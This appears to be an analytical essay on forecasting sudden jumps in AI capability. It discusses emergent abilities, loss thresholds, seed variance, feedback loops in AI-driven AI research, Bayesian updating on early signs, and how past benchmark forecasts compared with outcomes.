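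Partial credit therefore gives forecasters an early sign that is easy to measure. In the 20-step example, the score for individual steps is already 80 percent when the all-or-nothing score is 1 percent. However, partial credit alone doesn't show when a jump will happen. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six emergent tasks improved while the task scores were still flat, but they pointed out that this didn't predict where the scores would rise sharply. They also found jumps on tasks where the model only has to pick a category, so a long chain of steps can't explain them.

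Another reply is that the jump matters even if the arithmetic is right. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, observe that the result people care about is often all-or-nothing. A cyberattack that gets 19 of its 20 steps right usually fails. If a model's success rate on the whole attack rises from 12 to 54 percent, defenders face a sudden change, or a threshold crossing in the terms used here, even if its accuracy on single steps improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues make a good case that many such crossings are predictable in principle, but the consequences are no less serious for anyone who failed to predict them.

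Some jumps remain even when the score is changed. Snell and colleagues still found jumps on two standard tests when they measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several smooth measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time in small models. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the debate over scoring misses the point, because a network's abilities come from interactions among simple units and nobody can derive them from the units alone. This argument, even if correct, doesn't help a forecaster predict when an ability will appear. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of new abilities as contested.

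### Reliability over long tasks

The same arithmetic matters more for AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps to finish a job. If a system gets each step right with probability 0.99, it completes a chain of 69 steps half the time. Raising that probability to 0.999, an increase of less than one percentage point, lets it complete a chain ten times as long, 693 steps, half the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the system never recovers from one.

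The change can look like a jump for a particular job. The system would complete a 300-step job 5 percent of the time at the lower reliability and 74 percent of the time at the higher one. An employer who tried the system at 5 percent and gave up would be surprised by how well it worked a year later.

On a chart of time horizons, though, the same progress may just follow the existing trend. The length of the chain is roughly proportional to one divided by the error rate, so if errors halve every four months, the length doubles every four months. Long chains explain how steady progress can suddenly make a job worth automating, but the horizon itself jumps only if the error rate falls faster than before.

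That could happen if a system learned to check its own work. If a system makes errors on 1 percent of steps but catches and repairs half of them, its effective reliability is 0.995, which lengthens the chain from 69 to 138 steps. If it repairs 90 percent of them, the chain reaches 693 steps, even though its first attempts are no better. Forecasters should therefore track how often systems recover from mistakes as well as how often they make them.

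The weak part of this argument is the assumption that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is false even for the digits of a sum, although the assumption reproduced the pattern they were trying to explain. It also fits METR's results for GPT-5 poorly. If errors occurred at random, most tasks of similar length would have had mixed results, but only about a third did. Some tasks seem to contain a step the model can't do, and greater reliability on the other steps doesn't help the model complete those tasks.

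### Progress that ordinary tests miss

If a score stays at zero until an ability appears, a forecaster needs a measure that changes earlier, and training loss is one candidate. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tested them on 12 datasets, and plotted the scores against each model's loss instead of its size. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on the same curve, so a small model trained long enough to reach a large model's loss did as well as the large model.

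On eight datasets, scores rose from the beginning. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. (At that loss, the geometric average of the probabilities a model gives the correct next token is about 11 percent.) When Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions using the probability that each model gave the correct answer, a smooth measure, the bend in the curve remained.

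The Brier score gave less clear evidence of a threshold, since it also improved before that point. Du and colleagues discount this early improvement because the Brier score also depends on how a model divides its probability among the wrong answers. A supporter of the scoring explanation could reply that a change in this division might be a sign of hidden progress.

A loss threshold is hard to use for forecasting because a model has to cross it before anyone knows where it is. Du and colleagues trained 28 of their smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and these models stayed close to chance on the four difficult datasets. Nobody could have worked out from these models alone that the threshold was 2.2. The value is also specific to one set of texts and one way of dividing them into tokens, so it can't be applied directly to another company's model.

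Snell and colleagues found a way to predict such a threshold from models that have not yet reached it. They took saved copies of small OpenLLaMA models from different points in training and fine-tuned them, which means they trained them further on examples of a particular task. They varied the number of examples. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in training, than ordinary models, and more examples moved that point earlier still. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extended it down to the few examples a user might put in a prompt, which gave their prediction of the loss at which an ordinary model would start to succeed.

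They tried this on four benchmarks where larger models had already made the jump, and predicted the threshold to within 0.1 of the true loss on each. In the best cases, they needed only models trained with a quarter of the computing power at which the ability appeared.

The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). At that rate, a factor of four gives about a year of warning. Developers also learn to use computing power more efficiently, and the report estimates growth of about tenfold a year when this is included, which shortens the warning to about seven months. That would still be very useful to a government. But Snell and colleagues knew which abilities to test for, and a forecaster can't fine-tune a model for an ability that nobody has thought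 of.

A more ambitious approach is to look inside the network. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 models that measured how much using the earlier parts of a text reduced each model's loss when predicting later parts. In every model with more than one layer, this reduction rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The rise coincided with the formation of induction heads, small mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will come next.

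Induction heads depend on simpler parts in earlier layers, and those parts form first. Someone who understood the mechanism could have watched for them and predicted the rise. Something similar happens in grokking, where a network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly learns to solve them. When Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had grokked a form of addition, they found the general method building up inside it well before its score on new examples rose. In both cases, however, researchers worked out what to look for by studying models that already had the ability, and nobody knows which parts to look for when no model has the ability yet.

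### When luck decides which model jumps

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows that chance can strongly affect a model's ability, which most forecasts treat as fixed by its size and data. Training starts from a set of random numbers, called a seed, and a different seed produces a different model. Because training is expensive, researchers usually plot one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on addition with 200 seeds at each size and tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training.

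At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on longer sums and others had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the chance of success had been increasing before that. Results for some individual seeds also jumped, while those for others followed a nearly straight line.

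The researchers found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They made 80 copies of the model, replaced the last part of each with new random numbers, and trained each copy further on news articles mixed with exam questions. With 5 percent exam questions, most copies couldn't answer in the right format. With 10 percent, the copies split into two groups, and above 20 percent, all 80 answered at around chance level or better. The two groups remained when the researchers used a smooth measure of loss, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation. A model three times as large did not split when trained on 10 percent exam questions.

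Suppose a company trains four models of increasing size, with independent chances of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of acquiring some ability. The chances that each model is the first to acquire it are then as follows.

| Model | Chance of acquiring the ability | Chance that it is the first to do so |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 40% | 32% |
| Third | 60% | 29% |
| Fourth | 80% | 15% |

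(In the remaining 4 percent of cases, all four fail.) Even a forecaster who knew the middle column exactly couldn't confidently say which model would make the jump. Outsiders would see failure followed by success and look for something special about the model that jumped, though it may only have had a good random seed.

Training many copies of a small model could therefore give an early sign of a jump, if the copies split into those that have the ability and those that don't. A few successes among many failures show that models of that size can learn the ability, even if the flagship model of that size hasn't. But the researchers' language models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody is going to train a frontier model 80 times to see how much the results vary.

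The methods of Du and of Snell both start from the loss in initial training, so they may reveal little about an ability that comes from techniques applied later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from such techniques, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A good match on the open models of 2024 is therefore weak evidence that either method would have predicted the results of a frontier model in 2026.

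### AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasters worry most about a jump caused by a feedback loop. If AI systems can do AI research, better systems do it faster, which leads to still better systems. Genewein and colleagues explain that this could produce hyperbolic growth, the ever-steeper curve that warship sizes once roughly followed. In practice, some limit slows the growth before it reaches infinity, and the curve bends into an S. The size of the jump depends on how far capability rises before the bend, and they say nobody knows where that point lies for AI research.

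In a simple model, the loop depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Efficiency here means the amount of useful work the software gets from a given stock of computer chips. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient.

Now assume that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research a month. But ideas also get harder to find, and the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

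*time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)*

Even when machines do all the work, progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and it slows down if r is below 1. For example, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before if r is 1.5, and 1.35 times as long if r is 0.7.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, would then take about 20 months if r is 1.5, 30 months at a constant pace, and almost five years if r is 0.7. Even the fast case is strictly an acceleration rather than a jump, since each doubling is only a little quicker than the last. AI Impacts makes the same point about feedback loops but accepts that a fast enough loop would feel like a jump to anyone living through it.

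Much therefore depends on r, which is hard to measure. Genewein and colleagues report that the software efficiency of AI training has risen about threefold a year over the last decade, and they cite a newer estimate of about sixfold. These rates equal about 1.6 and 2.6 doublings a year. Dividing them by the yearly doublings in research effort gives r, so the value of r depends on what counts as effort.

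| What counts as research effort (growth rate assumed) | r if efficiency triples each year | r if efficiency grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments, growing fourfold a year | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Number of researchers, growing by half each year | 2.7 | 4.4 |

These are rough illustrations, and both growth rates for research effort are assumptions, although the first matches the growth of the largest training runs. The lower row almost certainly overstates r for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because it attributes to research effort some progress that came from having more computing power each year. The upper row has values of r both above and below 1, so a forecaster can't use these figures to rule out either an explosion or a fizzle.

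The main objection to the fast case is that research is bottlenecked by experiments, which need chips. If waiting for experiments takes 20 percent of research time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, research goes only five times as fast. If waiting takes half the time, it goes only twice as fast. In the model above, a thousand extra AI researchers have to share the same chips. Suppose that, as a result, each doubling of software efficiency speeds up research by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 2. Then even with r at 1.5, each doubling takes about 12 percent longer than the last, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

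Someone who expects an explosion can answer that better AI researchers would choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, so the bottleneck would loosen as they improved. This is the main point of disagreement, and past software growth doesn't settle it, because that growth came from human researchers with a growing supply of chips. AI Impacts is sceptical on more general grounds. It argues that positive feedback loops are common but very few run fast enough and long enough to dominate everything else, so anyone who expects AI to be an exception needs a specific argument. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

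The early sign to look for is software efficiency that doubles faster and faster without a matching increase in chips or staff. METR's investigation of Anthropic is an attempt to measure something close to this. The share of research tasks that AI systems complete is easier to publish but also easier to misread. OpenAI's agents complete many more such tasks than they did in March 2026, but if those tasks were not limiting the company's research, its overall pace may have changed little.

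### Will weaker versions come first?

Apart from feedback, a jump might come from a new method that works far better than anything before it. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known argument against expecting this. He argued that because many people are competing to build powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse system before anyone builds one that can transform the world, and a slightly worse one before that. Each of these weaker systems is worth a lot of money, so companies will sell it and people will use it. The most powerful system will then arrive in a world that weaker ones have already changed.

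Christiano turned this into a prediction that the world economy would complete a doubling within four years before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent now, so it would be hard to miss.

The argument is strongest where many people are already trying to improve a technology, because they will have found most of the easy gains. The first aeroplane arrived abruptly, but few people had been working on powered flight, and the machine was of little use for some years. Nuclear weapons are harder for Christiano to explain. Governments put enormous effort into them, yet they still arrived abruptly, because an incomplete atomic bomb is useless and the bomb relied on a physical process that no weaker explosive used.

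Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thinks that AI may have a threshold of this kind, and compares it to nuclear criticality. In a pile of uranium, an atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is 0.9, one split leads to 10 in total, and if k is 0.99, it leads to 100. If k is above 1, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it, and adding one more layer of uranium can be enough to raise k past that point.

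On this view, AI systems might improve themselves a little for years, with each gain leading to a smaller one until the gains stop. A slightly better system could then produce improvements that each lead to more than one further improvement of the same size. Weaker versions would have come first, as Christiano says, but using them would have given people little idea of what was coming.

In the research model above, r = 1 plays the same role as k = 1. When r is just above 1, progress accelerates slowly at first. At r = 1.05, each doubling takes 97 percent as long as the one before. Crossing the threshold leads to a sudden jump only if r rises well above 1 or doublings are already very fast. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore incomplete, because its conclusion also requires one of these conditions.

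The analogy also suggests that a good early sign would be a measurement that predicts when the threshold will be crossed. Enrico Fermi's team, which built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, measured neutrons as the pile grew and worked out beforehand when the reaction would sustain itself. AI researchers have no measurement nearly as good. Their closest equivalent is an estimate of r, which can't yet show whether they are above or below the threshold.

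Years of steady progress on benchmarks are only limited evidence for Christiano's view. He predicts such progress, but it could also precede a jump, just as a nuclear pile is stable before it reaches criticality. Large economic effects from AI systems that still fall short of people would be stronger evidence for his view. Strong evidence for Yudkowsky's would be a company whose AI made the company's own research many times faster while its products were still fairly ordinary.

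The history of AI software gives some support to Christiano's side. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of its efficiency gains to the cumulative effect of many small improvements, and far fewer to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Another breakthrough is possible, but it would be unusual.

### Unused resources and other arguments for a jump

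A jump could also come from unused resources. If the world has far more computing power than current methods can exploit, a method that can use all of it might leap ahead at once. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using it. The surplus would have to become useful suddenly, and some other jump would be needed to explain that. Genewein and colleagues report that investment in AI hardware is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so it seems unlikely that developers are leaving much hardware of this kind unused.

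Less expensive ways to improve performance are easier to overlook. For example, two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. If small changes keep producing large gains, current models can probably do more than their scores show, and a competent user may discover the additional capabilities without warning. Such gains are an early sign of a possible jump that outsiders can check for themselves.

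In 2018, AI Impacts published a review of eleven arguments for a jump, several of which have the same weakness as the one about hardware. One is that once a developer has trained a human-level system, it can run huge numbers of copies almost immediately. Copying can make a jump larger, but it can't start one. A new audio player can also be copied almost immediately, yet nobody notices a jump, because it replaces a slightly worse player that was already on every computer.

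Another argument is that humans have achieved vastly more than other apes after a small evolutionary change, so a small change in AI might matter as much. AI Impacts answers that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, not for physics or engineering. A process aimed at those skills from the start might have produced many intermediate stages. Humans may also owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence.

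The review also takes payoff thresholds seriously. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers who expected this would spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in the value buyers got for their money. But if nobody expected an AI ability to become valuable at a certain level, nobody would have spent the extra money in advance, and value for money could jump too.

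AI Impacts says that one finding that would change its mind is a substantial recent jump in AI on a measure people had already been working hard to improve. The gains of 2026 don't clearly qualify, since even Claude Fable 5.2's record ECI was only months ahead of the trend. A forecaster can reasonably put the probability of a jump above the historical base rate because of the feedback loop, whose conditions are at least partly in place. The possibility of an undiscovered method that would leave no trace beforehand is a much weaker reason to do so.

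The table sets out what to look for in each case, along with the commonest ways of being fooled.

| Possible cause | Early sign | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Many-step tasks with all-or-nothing results | Partial-credit scores rise while full success is still near zero; systems repair more of their own errors | One step remains impossible, so full success never comes |
| An ability that appears below a certain loss | Small fine-tuned models begin to beat chance | Fine-tuning has taught the answer format and not the ability |
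| Chance differences between training runs | Copies of a small model divide into successes and failures | The test is short, and a few copies were lucky on it |
| AI speeding up AI research | Software efficiency doubles faster with the same chips and staff | AI does more of the tasks, but experiments still set the pace |
| A new method | Large gains that other groups reproduce and that persist as models grow | The gain appears only in small models or on one benchmark |
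| Unused resources | Cheap changes to settings or software bring large gains | The new setting suits one test and does little elsewhere |

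## Setting a probability, and how past forecasts have done

When an early sign appears, a forecaster can calculate how much to raise the probability of a jump. The calculation starts from a prior, the probability before anyone saw the sign, which normally comes from the base rate. It also needs a likelihood ratio, how many times more likely the sign is when a jump is coming than when one is not.

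### One update, step by step

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that a single release in the next six months will put the ECI record at least a year's progress above its trend. The forecaster looks back over 18 half-years and finds no such jump. (All the numbers here are assumed.) Setting the prior at zero would be a mistake, because no evidence could ever raise it. Laplace's rule of succession, a common remedy, adds one imaginary half-year with a jump and one without. That makes one jump in 20 half-years, or a prior of 5 percent.

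Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a jump at 5 percent, then sees a possible sign of one: a new training method whose large gains other groups have reproduced. Assume such a method appears before 60 percent of jumps and in 15 percent of half-years when no jump is coming. The likelihood ratio is then 60/15, or 4. By Bayes' theorem, the forecaster multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. The prior odds are 1 to 19, so the new odds are 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17 percent.

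Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 2,000 half-years, 100 lead to a jump, and 60 of those show the sign. The sign also appears in 285 of the 1,900 half-years that don't lead to a jump. So 345 half-years show the sign, and 60 of them lead to a jump. Seeing the sign therefore raises the probability of a jump from 5% to about 17%, which means it is still a false alarm about five times out of six.

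Of the two percentages behind the factor of four, the 60 percent is harder to estimate than the 15 percent. A forecaster can estimate the 15 percent by going through ordinary half-years and counting the promising methods that other groups reproduced. There have been too few AI jumps to estimate the 60 percent by counting, so it has to come from other technologies or from an argument about the mechanism. If the sign appears in 30 percent of ordinary half-years, the ratio falls to 2 and the answer to about 10 percent. If it appears in only 5 percent, the answer rises to 39 percent.

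The sign is absent before 40 percent of jumps and in 85 percent of ordinary half-years, a ratio of 0.47, so its absence lowers the probability of a jump from 5 percent to 2.4 percent. If seeing a sign would raise an estimate, not seeing it has to lower the estimate, at least slightly.

Published indicators often have a smaller likelihood ratio than they seem to. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete doubled between March and October 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers would learn to pick suitable tasks whether or not a jump was coming, so some of the rise would appear either way.

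### Signs that share a cause

If a forecaster sees two signs, each with a ratio of 4, multiplying the odds by 16 would raise the probability from 5 percent to 46 percent. This is correct only if a forecaster who already knew whether a jump was coming would learn nothing more about one sign from seeing the other.

Suppose that when the first sign is present, the second appears 80 percent of the time if a jump is coming and 60 percent of the time if it is not. The second sign then multiplies the odds of a jump by only 1.33, raising the probability from 17 to 22 percent. If the second sign always accompanies the first, the probability stays at 17 percent.

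Someone who cites the ECI as one sign and a time horizon calculated from it as another has counted the same benchmark results twice. A chart described in Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) makes this mistake easy. Among the models METR tested, an increase of about five ECI points was associated with a doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success. Benjamin Todd, who founded the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index in a similar way to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long.

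Benchmark results can influence what people say in interviews. METR found that Anthropic staff reported large gains from using AI, which agreed with the company's index. But people who know the index is rising fast may judge their own progress more generously, so the interviews should probably count for less than if the staff had never seen it.

### Uncertainty about the trend

A forecaster can also be unsure what the trend is, and this makes extreme results more likely. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of five hours today, and the doubling time is either four or seven months, with equal probability. Suppose results a year from now will scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, so about two-thirds fall within a factor of 1.4 of it.

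| What the forecaster assumes | Chance of at least 40 hours | Chance of at least 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A doubling every seven months | 0.5% | almost zero |
| One trend halfway between the two | 10% | 0.05% |
| Equal chances of seven months and four | 25% | 1.1% |

The second and third forecasters have the same mean forecast, about 26 hours. But the one who allowed for both trends gives an 80-hour result more than 20 times the probability that the other does, without assuming that jumps ever happen.

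Under these assumptions, the horizon is about 27 times as likely to reach 40 hours with the faster trend as with the slower one. If it does, the probability that the faster trend was right all along rises from 50 percent to 96 percent, so the result may surprise a forecaster without being a jump.

### What forecasters predicted

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned on several AI benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) covered the same two tests in a tournament it ran in 2022. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the tournament's 38 resolved questions and concludes that participants underestimated AI on both tests and on a reading test called QuALITY. Superforecasters, who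 have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most.

FRI now runs LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares the panel's forecasts, including his own, with what has happened since. He expected more progress than most of the panel did on both FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark.

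| Question | Who forecast, and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | Steinhardt's forecasters, August 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU score, June 2022 | Steinhardt's forecasters, August 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Survey median, around the start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld score (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | Survey median, around the start of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
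| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, from August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd, from August 2025 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most of the LEAP panel | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

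The 2025 survey is the main exception to the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the survey's median forecast was basically right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but 20 percentage points too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench. Todd's record also has exceptions. He expected a time horizon of six hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2026, which still looks about right, and his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected that AI would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now.

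Todd finds that AI experts came closer than superforecasters and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. This is useful, but it rests on fewer independent errors than the table appears to show. The same few models set the records in mathematics, programming and long software tasks, and also brought in the revenue. If those models improved faster than people expected, every forecast that depended on them would have been too low at once. Counting each miss as separate evidence that forecasters are too cautious is the same mistake as multiplying correlated signs as if they were independent.

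### A trend too shallow, or a jump nobody expected

A forecaster who extends too shallow a trend falls further behind with each new model, and the remedy is a steeper line. Missing a jump is a different error, in which forecasts do well until one release and then are badly wrong. The remedy there is to assign a higher probability to results far above the line. A forecaster who confuses the two errors can end up with both a steeper line and an unjustified jump.

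Todd attributes his misses to misjudging the trend. In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one, but the new rate continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large on a logarithmic scale as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and he reports that his forecasts became more accurate. Assuming faster progress wouldn't have helped much if unexpected jumps had caused his misses.

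Cotra's forecast of January 2026 went wrong in a similar way. Extending the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours gave her somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026, and she raised her median to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours, which would take three doublings, or about one every four months from the model's release. So she gave only about a 20 percent chance to growth faster than that.

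By March Cotra had the result for Opus 4.6. She distrusted the exact figure of 12 hours but found other evidence persuasive. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. To reach that from 12 hours in February, the horizon would have to double roughly every three months and a week.

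Cotra's revision may turn out to be an overcorrection. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it falls at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since January. The estimates of how long tasks take people may also be consistently too high or too low. If ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for that error applies here, the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

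The same article gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* noted this pace early in 2026 and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been raising their spending on reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) from a low level, and could not keep doing so once it made up a sizable share of all computing costs. METR's figures showed no sign of a slowdown by November, though the prediction also covers 2027.

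Steinhardt's MATH question is the best candidate for a missed jump. When his forecasters made their predictions, the best published score was 6.9 percent. Almost all of the rise to 50.3 percent came with one release, Google's Minerva, in June 2022. Minerva scored about 34 percent when it answered each problem once, and 50 percent when it answered many times and submitted its most common answer. But MATH was barely a year old and had almost no earlier trend to compare the jump with.

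FrontierMath is harder to classify because its starting point is disputed. The record was 2 percent before OpenAI announced a result of about 24 percent for its o3 model. Measured from 2 percent, progress in log-odds was only slightly faster in 2026 than in 2025, so Todd's error looks like a misjudged trend. Measured from 24 percent, progress was about five times as fast in 2026 as in 2025, which suggests an acceleration. Sarma and colleagues point out that OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. A forecaster could therefore reasonably have discounted the 24 percent. The scores Todd gives for LiveCodeBench Pro don't show whether that record rose gradually or in one step.

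Forecasters have also taken seriously the possibility of a jump that didn't happen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments that larger training runs could produce an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt calculated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, and saw faster progress but no very large jumps.

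A year later Greenblatt erred in the other direction. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration either. METR then estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about two. If that estimate is right, Greenblatt and METR's team missed an acceleration. A forecaster should correct for this by allowing the trend to steepen, without assuming a jump.

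The MATH result is the only miss here that looks much like a jump. The rest of the record is a good reason to take the faster trend seriously and allow for further acceleration, but it gives little reason to raise the 5 percent prior that a single release will land a year above trend.

### The hardest case: mathematics

The largest miss may have been in mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

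As of late October, nobody had formally validated the solution, and Todd warned that doing so could take several years. The institute's rules require a published proof and at least two years for mathematicians to accept or reject it.

In early October OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A successful check shows that the statement written in Lean is proved, but a person still has to confirm that it matches the original problem. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Todd treats hundreds of open problems as solved, which is too strong for the manuscripts that neither a computer nor an independent mathematician has checked.

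The survey question therefore has no final answer yet. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, the event happened about 28 years before the median. If it fails, someone will have to decide whether any of the other results is important enough to count as a Millennium-type problem.

Researchers with a median of 2054 could still have given some chance to success by 2026. Someone who assumes a constant yearly chance of success, with even odds of success within 30 years, gives it about a 4.5 percent chance in the first two. Todd's own estimate was 7 percent by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". If the proof is correct, someone who said 50 percent did better on this question, having given the outcome about seven times the probability that Todd did.

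Todd offers two explanations, which involve different errors. He did not expect models to master FrontierMath so quickly, which is another misjudged trend. He also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. That second error is about a threshold crossing, because steady gains on known problems may have carried models past the point where they could solve open ones. We can't tell which error mattered more from the number of Millennium problems solved by AI, because that number was zero every year until it became, perhaps, one.

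### Whether the gains reach real work

Most of this record concerns tasks with checkable answers. Naam argues that such tasks badly misrepresent what AI can do inside the companies that build it. Naam calculates that the time horizon at 80 percent success is about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. Estimates from ECI scores and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure is more generous than the company's own because Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

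Other critics had made parts of this case before the company data existed. In May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar and that Claude Mythos, which had seemed to break METR's chart, was not far from trend on the ECI. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them all, none requires working with other agents, and few involve severe penalties for mistakes. Witkin also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and too closely connected to METR.

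Part of Naam's gap probably comes from whose speed is used to measure task length. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google report times typical of their own specialists, the remaining difference could be only three- or fourfold. Even the full 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If internal horizons doubled every four months, as benchmark horizons do, they would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months.

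Naam replies that they are growing much more slowly. OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. On two-to-four-hour tasks, the rates were 23 percent in March and 46 percent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, they were 13 and 35 percent. The time horizons below are calculated from these rates, assuming that the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount each time task length doubles and that the middle of each range represents all the tasks in it.

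| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The lower row is much less certain because it depends on extending the line far below the tasks in the data. At face value, the table shows that OpenAI's agents were getting better at long tasks almost as fast as METR's trend would suggest, but were hardly becoming more reliable on short ones. Naam's data are therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts of dependable automation, but weaker evidence against a forecast that an agent will sometimes succeed at a much longer task. Occasional success may be enough if a person can easily check the result.

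Success also varies with the kind of work. Working without help, OpenAI's agents completed 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that run its models, according to Infobae. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas.

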